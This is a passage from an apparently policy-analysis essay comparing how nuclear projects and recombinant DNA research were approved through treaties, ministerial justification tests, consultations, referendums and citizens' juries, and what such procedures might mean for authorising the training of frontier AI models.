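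Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, tested these duties. The UK government approved it in 2013 without notifying other countries, because it considered a serious accident so improbable that significant harm abroad was unlikely. A German member of parliament and an Irish environmental group complained. In 2016 the committee that oversees compliance with the convention found that the UK had broken it by not notifying other countries, because the UK could not rule out that a major accident would harm them.

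The finding did not stop the project. EDF, the French company building the station, committed to the investment later that year. The UK invited comments from several other countries in 2017, after it had already made the main decision.

The committee's reasoning would suit frontier AI because it entitles other countries to be notified even when no one has settled how probable a catastrophe is. A government that thought the danger remote would still have to notify them unless it could rule the danger out. A similar treaty for AI would require governments to notify one another before a company began to train a frontier model. They would also have to publish an assessment of the risk and reply to comments from abroad.

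An equivalent of the Espoo Convention for frontier AI would be harder to operate than the original. Every country would count as affected, including rivals that might use the assessment to copy the model or attack it. Developers also plan new models in months, while a nuclear power station takes years. Espoo's duties apply when a government decides whether to approve a project, but no US authority has to approve a training run, so Congress would have to require approval before other countries could comment on the decision. The United States signed the Espoo Convention in 1991 but has never ratified it.

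## What did the UK's nuclear justification consultations ask, and what did they change?

In the UK, nobody may introduce a new kind of nuclear reactor until a minister has decided that its benefits outweigh the harm its radiation may do to people's health. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the decision. This test, called regulatory justification, resembles a decision on whether to allow a class of frontier models because it concerns a whole technology and comes before anyone builds it. Since 2008 the government has held five public consultations on applications to justify reactors. Ministers have approved four designs and refused none.

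### Where the test comes from

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends three principles for protecting people from radiation. Justification means nobody should adopt a new practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does them or society enough good to offset the harm. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. Dose limitation means capping the dose any one person may receive.

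Justification comes before the other two principles because they cannot replace it. A shoe shop that X-rays its customers' feet exposes them for no good reason, even if it keeps every dose tiny. But a benefit to society can be enough to justify exposure, so the principle is less demanding than Hansson's, which requires a system of risks to work to the advantage of the person exposed.

A 1996 European directive made justification a legal duty, and the UK implemented it through the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004. The minister weighs economic, social and other benefits against "health detriment", the loss of length and quality of life in a population exposed to radiation.

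The minister applies this test to a "class or type of practice", such as generating electricity with a particular reactor design, not to a power station at a particular place. The result "is not a decision on whether to build new nuclear power stations", according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2010), the decision document for a French design called the EPR. The minister also does not compare nuclear power with wind or gas, or one reactor with another. Before a company can build, it must get planning consent and environmental permits, and regulators must examine the design in detail and license the site.

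Later events support the government's description. Ministers approved three designs between 2010 and 2014, but only the EPR is under construction in the UK. The companies behind the other two gave up their British projects, largely because they could not finance them.

Even so, no new design can go ahead without a justification decision. Refusal would stop the design, although approval would not settle the later decisions.

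### The procedure

The 2004 Regulations set out these steps:

1. Somebody applies to the Justifying Authority, which for reactors is a Secretary of State, a senior minister. The applicant in every reactor case described here was the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body.
2. The minister decides whether the practice is new. It is new if nobody carried it out in the UK before a cut-off date and no minister has already justified it. An existing practice needs no decision.
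3. The minister consults the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and a list of public bodies known as statutory consultees. These include the regulators for nuclear safety, health, food and the environment.
4. Under regulation 17, the minister may also hold "an inquiry or other hearing" if it seems expedient.
5. If the minister decides in favour, the decision takes the form of new regulations, which each House must approve.
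6. Under regulation 10, the minister may reassess the decision later if important new evidence appears.

Members of the public have no formal role in these steps unless the minister invites them. The government has usually consulted them twice, first on the industry's application and then on the minister's proposed decision.

### The judgment of 2007

A court case shaped the first of these consultations. In 2003 the government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. In 2006, after a twelve-week consultation on energy policy, it announced that it supported building them. The environmental group Greenpeace took the government to court.

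In February 2007 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. Mr Justice Sullivan found that the consultation paper was adequate only as an early survey of the issues. It contained no proposal on new reactors for people to respond to and too little about their cost and waste disposal. Important information on both came out only after the consultation closed. People were entitled to what the government had specifically promised them.

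Tony Blair, then prime minister, said that the ruling would affect the consultation but not the policy, and he was right. The court could make ministers consult again and explain themselves better, but it could not decide whether nuclear power was a good idea. In May 2007 the government began a much larger consultation, which included nine events for a representative sample of the public. It then published a white paper in favour of new nuclear power. Later, in 2008, the market research industry's standards board upheld a complaint from Greenpeace about the events, finding that some of the material risked leading participants towards a particular answer.

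### The EPR and the AP1000

In 2007, alongside the larger consultation, the government consulted on how to carry out justification. In June 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association applied for a single decision covering four "evolutionary" light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The Department of Energy and Climate Change chose to treat each design as a separate practice. By then one of the four companies had withdrawn its design from the regulators' detailed assessment and another had suspended its involvement. That left the EPR and the AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse.

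The consultation on the application opened in December 2008 and lasted 14 weeks. The department asked mainly how it should classify the reactors and whether the application contained enough information, though it also invited comments on the industry's arguments. It received 196 written responses from companies, campaigners, councils, public bodies and individuals.

In November 2009 the department published draft decisions in favour of both reactors and opened a second consultation, which lasted 15 weeks and drew 180 responses. This time the department asked people directly whether they agreed that the benefits justified the harm. It also asked about health, waste, safety, carbon emissions and the economy, and invited people to name anything the minister had missed.

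On 19 January 2010 the department held an open meeting in London, with the nuclear regulators and the industry association present. Several attendees called for a public inquiry. None of them put a question directly to the regulators or the applicant, according to the UK government's statement on whether to hold an inquiry, *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. Greenpeace (2010) complained in its consultation response that this was the only meeting on the draft decisions. The department held local events about nuclear planning policy in the same months but chose not to discuss justification at them.

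A new government made the final decision. Chris Huhne became energy secretary after the May 2010 election, and his party, the Liberal Democrats, had campaigned against new nuclear power stations. He approved both reactors that October, and the regulations passed in November after both Houses had considered them. The Department of Energy and Climate Change told Parliament in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Justification Decision* (2010) that no evidence from any of the consultations had caused the government to question its view that the benefits outweighed the harm.

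### The refused inquiry

Supporters of an inquiry wanted a chair independent of the government who would let opponents cross-examine the industry's witnesses. Officials running a written consultation can summarise an objection and reply to it without taking further questions from the objector, whereas a barrister at an inquiry can keep pressing a witness to produce the evidence or admit there is none.

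Greenpeace also argued that a minister who had repeatedly urged the building of new reactors should not judge whether they were justified. It questioned the technical advice because the minister's consultants included two former senior managers of a company that had once owned Westinghouse. It thought the public had too little time, since the government was asking people to read thousands of pages on planning policy and reactor design during the same weeks.

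Dorfman (2010), a researcher who coordinated a group of academics concerned about nuclear consultation, added in *Why nuclear "Justification" isn't enough* that Parliament would examine the matter only after the minister had decided. He expected the policy to be almost impossible to reopen by then. He also objected that the minister would decide before anyone had settled where to build the reactors or how to dispose of their waste.

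Huhne refused to hold the inquiry, pointing out that its purpose would have been to help him make a decision that remained his. He thought the three consultations and the advice he had taken from regulators, consultants and a group of independent experts had already brought out the arguments on each side. He also thought cross-examination would add little, because opponents had been able to test the evidence in writing, and that an inquiry would cost everyone involved money and delay companies' investment decisions.

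Huhne's concern about delay had some basis. The inquiry into Sizewell B, the last nuclear power station the UK had built, sat for 340 days in the 1980s and ended in approval. His claim that cross-examination would add little is weaker, because nobody can know in advance what a witness will concede. The government also had an interest in the outcome. It listed justification among the "facilitative actions" it would take to help companies invest in new nuclear power, though it promised to consider each step on its merits. Huhne's party had opposed new reactors, so personal enthusiasm is unlikely to explain his decision, but he belonged to a government that wanted them built.

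### Weighing without numbers

Greenpeace's most serious criticism was that the minister had never said how much harm he was weighing. In the EPR decision, the department acknowledged that it had to balance benefits and detriments "in areas which are not obviously comparable", but it didn't consider this an obstacle.

The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the radiation's effect on the body. At the time of the decision, the average person in the UK received 2.7 millisieverts a year, about 84 per cent of it from natural sources. The law caps a member of the public's exposure at 1 millisievert a year, excluding natural and medical radiation, and a new power station should add no more than 0.3. The Health Protection Agency, then the government's adviser on radiation, estimated that a dose of 1 millisievert a year adds a one in 20,000 annual risk of fatal cancer.

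These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a reactor gave 10,000 neighbours the full 0.3 millisieverts every year, and that risk is proportional to dose, as radiation protection generally assumes:

0.3 × (1 ÷ 20,000) × 10,000 = 0.15 deaths a year

Over a reactor's 60-year working life, this comes to nine deaths. The true figure would almost certainly be much lower, since the 0.3 limit applies to the people most exposed. But a minister could weigh even an exaggerated figure against the benefits, which might include deaths avoided by burning less coal.

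The government did not publish such an estimate because it thought that multiplying tiny doses by large populations produced alarming totals from doubtful assumptions. It preferred to rely on the dose limits. Greenpeace replied that the government could have published the figures with a warning about their uncertainty. It also wanted the minister to multiply the damage from an accident by its probability, using the safety analyses that the reactor companies were already preparing. Greenpeace argued that under the government's approach, every reactor that could operate legally would pass the test, however slight its benefits.

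The government had a reasonable answer to part of this. Justification comes early, before designers have settled many details, and the regulators could later refuse to let anyone build an unsafe reactor. But in those later stages, regulators decide only whether a reactor is safe enough. The minister decided that the country should have it and relied largely on the regulators to keep the harm small, so nobody had to compare a stated amount of harm with a stated amount of benefit.

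The government's view was that the law required it to consider only radiological harm within the UK, which excluded uranium mining and milling because the UK imports its uranium. In the consultants' example, mining and milling accounted for over 90 per cent of the total radiological harm, and operating the reactor for about 4 per cent. Because respondents had raised mining, the government examined it anyway and concluded that the harm was limited.

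### The reactor nobody came to discuss

In December 2013 the industry association applied for a decision on the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), a design from the Japanese-American venture Hitachi-GE. The department again consulted first on the application and then on a draft decision. *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (Department of Energy and Climate Change, 2014) records 66 responses to the first consultation and 13 to the second.

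The department also offered to hold a public event, but nobody registered an interest in attending. The minister approved the design in December 2014.

People may not have responded because they had no objection to the reactor, because they had concluded from the previous case that objecting was pointless, or because they never heard about the consultation. The number of responses doesn't show which explanation is right. Still, a consultation on a highly controversial technology drew only 13 replies, which suggests that an open invitation is a poor way to involve the public in a technical decision.

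### The Rolls-Royce reactor

The most recent case concerns a small modular reactor that Rolls-Royce SMR plans to assemble largely from factory-made parts. The industry association applied in July 2024. Responsibility for these decisions had moved in 2020 to the environment secretary, who heads the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). This partly met Greenpeace's earlier complaint, because the minister in charge of energy policy no longer made the decision.

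Defra consulted for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2025, and asked three questions:

- Did people agree that the reactor belonged to a new class or type of practice?
- Was the proposed definition of that practice suitable for a decision?
- Was the information in the application suitable for Defra to assess the benefits and harms?

None of the three questions asked whether the benefits outweighed the harm or whether the government should allow the reactor. Someone who strongly opposed nuclear power could truthfully have answered yes to all three. Defra's *Consultation on the Nuclear Industry Association's Application for Regulatory Justification* (2025) also told respondents that it did not cover wider nuclear policy or where reactors should go.

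The consultation received 50 responses, 40 from individuals and 10 from organisations or community groups. Just over half of respondents agreed that the practice was new, and 70 per cent were content with the definition and with the information. The UK government's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, the decision document for this reactor, also describes objections that went beyond the questions. Five responses cited research or experts' views on radiation and health, three raised the cost, and four raised effects on water and the wider environment. Several pointed out that the UK has no underground site for disposing of its most dangerous nuclear waste. The government acknowledged this and said it was looking for one in England and Wales.

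Defra had said it would use the responses to prepare a draft decision and expected to consult on that draft too. In February 2026, the UK government was still promising on its consultation page, *Rolls-Royce small modular reactor* (2025), to publish a summary of the responses later that year. Instead, on 13 March, the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, published her final decision to approve the reactor, as Defra announced in *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The public therefore had no chance to comment on her reasoning before the decision became final.

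The government said it did not hold another consultation because the evidence was so clearly in favour of the reactor that one "would not serve a useful purpose" and would be a poor use of public money. The law did not require one, and the equivalent consultation in 2014 had drawn 13 responses and changed nothing. But a consultation would have let people comment on whether the evidence was strong enough. The government also admitted that it could not yet determine the cost of the reactor's electricity, the exact quantities of its waste or the precise effects of an accident. It expected the reactor to produce more high-level waste per unit of energy than the large reactors already approved.

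Dropping the consultation might also raise a legal question. In 2007 the High Court held the government to its promise to consult, but English courts generally enforce such promises only if they are clear and unqualified. A statement that the government "expected" to consult again may not be enough.

The government was also more committed to this reactor than a neutral judge would have been. It had awarded the project a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and a state-owned company had picked Rolls-Royce SMR as its preferred bidder to develop the UK's first small reactors. In November 2025, while the consultation was still open, the government announced that it expected to build them at Wylfa in north Wales. The contract still needed final approval, but respondents could fairly have wondered whether refusal was a real possibility.

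The Scottish Government opposes new nuclear power stations that use current technology. The approval covered Scotland anyway, because nuclear energy policy is reserved to the UK government. But planning is devolved, so Scottish ministers can still refuse permission to build the reactor there. Voters in Scotland and Northern Ireland thus have some protection at a later stage, whereas in England and Wales a UK minister decides whether such projects get planning consent.

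The approval could take effect only after both Houses had passed the necessary regulations. Members can accept or reject such regulations but cannot amend them, and the House of Commons has not rejected any regulations since 1979. The vote makes elected politicians answerable for the result, but ministers rarely have reason to fear defeat.

### A proposal to drop the step

In November 2025, an independent taskforce that the government had commissioned published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review*, which proposed abolishing justification for light-water reactors. All four approved designs are light-water reactors.

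The record offers some support for the proposal. Ministers have asked the same question about four similar reactors and reached the same answer in much the same words. The Rolls-Royce decision took 20 months and relied heavily on experience with earlier reactors of the same type. About a fifth of respondents thought the reactor was an existing practice, in which case it would have needed no decision. If the government had accepted the industry's broad definition in 2008, one decision might have covered several of these designs. Regulators would still examine the safety of each reactor.

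An opponent could reply that justification is the only step at which a minister has to weigh a reactor design's benefits against its harm to health, give reasons and put the result to a vote. Similar reactors may also differ in important ways, such as how much waste they produce. And renewable energy has become much cheaper since 2010, so a country may no longer want a technology it approved earlier. A periodic review of the whole family of reactors would address this concern with less repetition, but only if ministers were seriously prepared to say no.

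The government simplified the process for the Rolls-Royce reactor without waiting for a change in the law. It kept the justification step but dropped the consultation on the draft decision. It describes its response to the taskforce as part of the prime minister's effort to make nuclear regulation more efficient while keeping robust protection for the public.

### Did any of this change an outcome?

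The five consultations drew 505 responses in total, though some people and organisations probably responded more than once.

| Reactor | Period | Subject | Did the government ask whether people agreed with the decision? | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR, AP1000 | December 2008 to March 2009 | Application | No | 196 |
| EPR, AP1000 | November 2009 to February 2010 | Draft decisions | Yes | 180 |
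| UK ABWR | From February 2014 | Application | No | 66 |
| UK ABWR | July to October 2014 | Draft decision | Yes | 13 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | October to December 2025 | Application | No | 50 |

No consultation led a minister to refuse a reactor, and the government said in 2010 that none of the evidence it received had made it doubt its conclusion. A critic can say that ministers had chosen nuclear power before consulting and treated the responses as objections to answer, and the questions asked in 2025 fit this view well.

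A defender of the process can argue that a good proposal should still be approved after consultation. If the reactors were worth having, approval was the right result, and a process that overturned it because 100 campaigners had written in would have been worse. The respondents were self-selected and represented only themselves. Four approvals are too few to show that no application can fail the test, especially as companies are unlikely to pay for an application they expect to lose.

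Both could be right, because a government can be biased towards a good decision. But the process gave outsiders little way to tell whether this had happened. An inquiry with an independent chair would have given them better evidence, even if it had reached the same conclusion.

The consultations did have smaller effects. Respondents persuaded the government to consider uranium mining, even though the government believed it could ignore the issue. Officials published the responses in 2010 and 2014 and had to give reasons for rejecting the main objections.

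Published reasons are useful to people who opposed a decision and lost, because newspapers and members of Parliament can check the argument and a court can examine it. A judge may consider whether the minister misread the law or consulted unfairly, but not whether a reactor is a good idea. Greenpeace made a legal argument when it claimed that the wording of the directive required the minister to estimate the harm in a population. In Pettit's terms, the published reasons give people a way to contest the decision, and the vote in Parliament gives them somebody to hold responsible. The public has neither when a developer privately decides to train a frontier model.

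### A justification test for frontier AI

A legislature could adopt a similar test for AI. An industry body might apply for permission to train general-purpose models using more than a certain amount of computing power. A minister would weigh the benefits against the harm and publish the reasons. The legislature would then vote to grant or refuse the strong permission that developers now lack.

Several features of the nuclear test would carry over to frontier AI. The decision comes before anyone adopts the technology, and the applicant has to make the case for it. An approved company still has to pass later safety checks, and a minister can reopen the decision when new evidence appears. It would also make sense to give the decision to a minister who is not responsible for promoting the AI industry.

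Defining the practice would be harder. If each model needed its own decision, the procedure would be far too slow, because the EPR took 29 months from application to final regulations and AI companies release new models every few months. A single decision for all frontier models would be quicker, but legislators would be approving systems whose abilities nobody could yet describe. They could reduce this problem by making approval expire after a year or two, or when models reached a specified new ability.

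The nuclear test also depends on institutions that don't exist for AI. A minister could approve a reactor before many details were settled because the Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse a licence or halt work at a plant. The UK institute that tests AI models can only make recommendations. The Rolls-Royce decision drew on thousands of reactor-years of experience with similar designs, but nobody has comparable experience with a new frontier model. A government might defend leaving foreign uranium mines out of its assessment. But a US government that counted only harm at home would ignore nearly 96 per cent of the people an AI catastrophe could kill, even if a treaty like Espoo required it to hear from them.

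The biggest obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure the harm from AI. Scientists can estimate the danger of a dose of radiation largely because they tracked the health of survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has no unit equivalent to the millisievert, no legal limit on the risk a model may impose, and no record of catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Informed estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from well below 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

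Ministers could still reach a decision, since they approved reactors without adding up the harm even though they had much better data. But for reactors they could point to dose limits that somebody else had set and that inspectors could check. A minister who found a frontier model justified would have only a personal judgement that the benefits outweighed the harm, and consultation respondents would have no figures with which to challenge it. Before anyone could apply the test seriously, a legislature would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept and what evidence a developer must produce to show that a model stays below that level.

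## Have lay people ever decided whether a hazardous technology goes ahead?

In the UK's nuclear consultations, a minister made the decision after members of the public had commented. Authorities elsewhere have sometimes given lay people a much larger part in such decisions. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approved disputed genetic research in 1977, and Austrian voters refused to let a finished nuclear power station open in 1978. A citizens' jury in South Australia rejected a plan to import nuclear waste in 2016, and a random sample of South Koreans chose to complete two partly built reactors in 2017.

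### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different species, for instance by putting a human gene into a bacterium. In the mid-1970s some biologists feared it could create a new disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the least dangerous experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, where lower air pressure would keep germs from drifting out.

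Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, was against it. The city council held two crowded hearings, and at the second, in July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members himself, approaching residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. In a letter to the council, held in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two alternatives. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time fighting over the neutral votes. He decided against a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their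 minds.

His nine choices included a nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired the board. Its members were not chosen by lot, and the medical expertise among them made it less of a lay body than its reputation suggests.

Sullivan asked the board only to consider whether the proposed P3 research "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City", not whether the research was worth doing or whether people should alter genes at all. The board formally advised the health commissioner, who was also its chair, and the council had not promised to follow its advice.

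Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 they unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead safely under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February the council voted unanimously to make almost all of their recommendations law. The city's rules required the committees overseeing the research to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and required specific safety training for workers, according to the National Library of Medicine. A new citizens' committee then took over monitoring the laboratories. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that members of the old board advised it on how to do so.

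Both sides seem to have respected the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that its members had done a "highly successful job" of educating themselves. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. Vellucci's reaction is less clear, because the Crimson reported in one article that he voted for the research and in another that he objected to it.

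The popular account credits the board with helping to attract the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, as well as settling an argument. An opinion piece in the Observer (2026) claims that companies came "precisely because the ground rules were known", and that this helped make Kendall Square, next to MIT, a world centre of the industry. The piece offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible, because a company choosing where to build wants to know that the council won't shut its laboratory a year later.

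But there are other explanations for the industry's growth. Harvard and MIT supplied many of the founders and scientists, and the city had cleared land in Kendall Square for redevelopment in the 1960s. The council wrote its 1977 rules with university research in mind, and passed another ordinance in 1981 to deal with companies. South San Francisco, which had no citizens' board like the one in Cambridge, became a rival centre after the biotechnology company Genentech settled there. Strict local rules and citizen oversight did not stop the industry from growing in Cambridge. To show that they helped, a historian would need records of companies choosing Cambridge over other towns because of its rules.

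### Austria's finished power station

By 1978 Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was built and ready to start. Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government wanted to open it, but the opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support the year before (House of Austrian History, *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*), and protests were growing. The Social Democrats' own youth organisation proposed a referendum.

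Austria's parliament can put a law it has passed to a popular vote, according to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*. Austrians voted on whether parliament's decision of 7 July 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, described on the ballot paper as "commissioning of the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant", should become law. Every eligible voter could take part, and the result was binding. Voters had no common briefing and learned about the plant from the government, newspapers, public meetings and protesters.

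On 5 November, voters rejected opening the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, a margin of 29,469, according to the plant's published history. Turnout was about 64 per cent.

It is hard to say how many people were voting about nuclear power. During the campaign Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, and members of the People's Party then became especially active against the plant, according to the House of Austrian History. The margin was so small that voters who wanted to get rid of the chancellor could have decided the result. Kreisky did not resign, and six months later he won a general election with an absolute majority. Many of his voters must therefore have been willing to keep the government but reject its power station.

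Parliament banned nuclear power in Austria by law in December 1978, and the environmental group Naturschutzbund reports that the vote was unanimous. Kreisky and the government that followed his still looked into starting the plant. Its owners kept it in working order until March 1985, when they agreed to liquidate the company. The plant's total cost reached 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), including upkeep after the vote.

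### South Korea's two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to abandon two reactors already under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were a little under 30 per cent complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won, or $1.4 billion. Moon's government set up an independent committee instead of cancelling them outright. The committee, chaired by the former Supreme Court judge Kim Ji-hyung, was to find out what citizens would decide after studying the question. Moon promised to respect its recommendation, though no law obliged him to. The state-owned company building the reactors stopped work for three months, at an expected cost of about $88 million, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

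The committee used a form of deliberative poll. It first surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and asked whether they were willing to take part. From those who agreed, it drew 500 at random, matching the survey's proportions by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 478 attended an orientation in September and 471 stayed to the end, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation.

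Participants received a 70-page book. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and the science, and the two sides each wrote a chapter making their case. The participants then met for three days in October to question the experts and talk in small groups.

The committee's report gives their opinions at each stage. A second survey, at the orientation, did not ask which option people preferred.

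| Survey | Complete the reactors | Abandon them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, at the start of the October session | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, at the end, with "undecided" allowed | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, choosing between the two options | 59.5% | 40.5% | not offered |

Deliberation mainly helped undecided people to reach a view, and they divided in much the same way as everyone else. Support for completing the reactors rose by 23 percentage points, and support for abandoning them rose by 13. Among people who already had an opinion in the first survey, 57 per cent wanted to complete the reactors, close to the final 59.5 per cent. These totals can hide people who switched in opposite directions. In *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, Jung (2017) reported Kim as saying that many participants in their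 20s and 30s had changed their minds.

The 19-point gap far exceeded the survey's margin of error. Moon accepted the result even though it went against his own policy, and his spokesman called the debate "fair".

Work on the reactors resumed soon afterwards. Aju Daily noted that the recommendation set back Moon's plan to phase out nuclear power. But the committee had also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53 per cent of participants wanted the country to rely on it less. Moon went ahead with the phase-out and cancelled reactors that were not yet under construction.

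Most of the losing side seems to have accepted the decision. In the final survey, 93 per cent of participants said they would respect the result even if it went against their own view. However, Greenpeace and some local residents continued a lawsuit they had begun in 2016 against the construction permit. People living near the site had no extra weight in the deliberation, although they would bear most of the danger. The company later set up a citizen monitoring group, which has observed the construction since 2018, according to The Asia Business Daily.

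The verdict settled South Korea's nuclear policy only briefly. Later governments returned to building reactors, and Financial News (2026) reports two government polls in which more than six in ten respondents supported new ones.

### South Australia's waste jury

In May 2016 a royal commission, an independent inquiry set up by the state government, recommended that South Australia pursue a facility for storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. It estimated that the facility could earn A$100 billion more than it cost. The state premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted to know whether the public would agree.

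A first jury of about 50 people chose the parts of the commission's report that everyone should discuss. To recruit it, organisers wrote to 25,000 randomly chosen households and received 1,121 replies (4.5 per cent), according to Participedia's *Get to Know Nuclear* (2016). Officials then toured the state for several months. A second jury of 328 people, including some members of the first, then met for six days over three weekends to consider under what circumstances, if any, the state could store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries.

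In November about two thirds of the jurors opposed taking the idea any further, while the rest would have continued to investigate it on certain conditions. Many jurors did not trust the commission's economic forecasts or the government's ability to run such a facility. They also gave great weight to the objections of Aboriginal people, whose experience of the nuclear industry in the state had been bad.

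The result was very different from a survey of 4,000 South Australians, in which 43 per cent supported pursuing a facility and 37 per cent opposed it. Jurors may have turned against the plan as they learned more about it, or the jury may have been skewed from the start. A critic argued in InDaily's *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016) that people who loathe everything nuclear are more willing to give up three weekends than people who don't much care. Such a skew is more likely because the invitations went out after the question had become public. Jurors also chose many of their own witnesses, so any initial leaning could have carried over into the evidence they heard.

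In *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson (2017) defends the recruitment as "remarkably free from skews and biases". She was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the jury. The organisers had matched jurors to the population by demographic profile, not by attitude to nuclear waste. A group can have the right mix of ages and still contain too many opponents of nuclear power. The Korean committee avoided most of this problem by first asking people's opinions and then matching its sample to those opinions.

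Carson is more open about the jury's problems. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no whatever they heard, and about 30 comments to the organisers mentioned intimidation. Sessions ran late and cut into the time for writing the report. The government had allowed six months for the whole consultation, but she thinks two years would have been ideal. Its leaflets also gave jurors reason to suspect that it was promoting the plan. Even so, she thinks the jury's refusal showed that a citizens' jury is not a rubber stamp.

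Weatherill's government had wanted the public's input to be "central to the final decision", but it had not promised to follow the jury. In his formal response to parliament, he treated the verdict as opposition to the proposal "in its current form", although most jurors had rejected it in any form. Weatherill (2016), in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, cited the more favourable survey and said that only a referendum could show whether the public consented. If voters agreed, the local Aboriginal community could still veto a facility on its land. Meanwhile, the government would not change any law or policy.

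No referendum took place. The opposition Liberal Party had already withdrawn its support, and the head of the state's main business lobby, who had been the plan's strongest advocate, said that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead", according to InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016). InDaily's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this* reported that Weatherill agreed the following June that the plan was dead. He blamed the loss of support from both parties and said he did not regret holding the jury. The jury may have helped to end the plan, but nobody can tell whether it would have done so alone.

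### Why some results held better than others

| Case | Question | Already spent | Promise to follow the result | Reaction of the losers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Would P3 research endanger public health? | Little, as Harvard was still planning the laboratory | None | A leading opponent praised the board | Approved with conditions |
| Austria | Should a law opening the plant take effect? | The plant was finished | Legally binding | Governments looked for ways to open the plant for years | Refused |
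| South Korea | Complete two reactors or abandon them? | About $1.4 billion | The president's word | Participants largely accepted it, but a lawsuit continued | Approved |
| South Australia | Under what circumstances, if any, could the state take foreign waste? | Mainly the cost of inquiries and consultation | Input would be "central" | The premier proposed a referendum, then gave up | Refused |

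A clear question made it harder for the authorities to reinterpret the answer. The Austrian and Korean governments asked about particular plants, so they knew exactly what the public had decided. The open question in South Australia let jurors set conditions, which a yes-or-no vote would not have allowed, but it also left Weatherill more room to argue about what they meant.

Prior spending does not explain the results. Austrians rejected a finished power station, while Koreans chose to complete reactors that were less than a third built. The Cambridge board and the South Australian jury both considered early-stage plans and reached opposite conclusions. Money already spent may still have influenced individual voters, since abandoning a plant visibly wastes it.

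A promise to follow the result seems to have mattered more, even if it was not legally binding. Moon had made his promise publicly and would have been damaged politically if he had broken it. The Cambridge council was free to ignore the board, but a unanimous verdict after 100 hours of work would have been awkward to reject. Weatherill had made only a vague commitment, and he was the only one of these leaders to propose asking the public again.

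In every case the result went against a prominent politician's position. Vellucci and Moon opposed technologies that lay people approved, while Kreisky and Weatherill supported projects that lay people refused. The UK's nuclear consultations, by contrast, never changed a minister's mind about a reactor. This suggests that lay people can be independent of the government that consults them, at least when they answer the main question rather than just comment on a decision. But these cases may be well known because surprising results attract more attention.

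### What four cases can prove

In the cases on record, lay people approved two hazardous technologies and refused two. A board that included a nun and a nurse let Harvard's biologists proceed, and most of the Korean participants voted for nuclear reactors six years after the Fukushima disaster in neighbouring Japan. These approvals are hard to explain if the public rejects any technology that sounds frightening, as some supporters of AI development fear and some critics hope.

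That is about as far as the evidence goes. Even if the four cases were a random sample, a public that refused 80 per cent of all hazardous technologies would still produce two approvals and two refusals about 15 per cent of the time:

6 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 0.15

These cases are not a random sample. Authorities rarely let lay people decide whether a hazardous technology goes ahead, and they may do so mainly when experts or parties are already divided. The cases also differ in country, decade, technology and procedure, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences produced a given result. It is also unclear which decisions were right. Cambridge has had decades of recombinant DNA research without the plague that Vellucci feared, which supports the board's judgement. Austrians avoided the risk of an accident at Zwentendorf but lost the plant's electricity, and people still disagree about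 whether that was a good decision.

### From a laboratory to a frontier model

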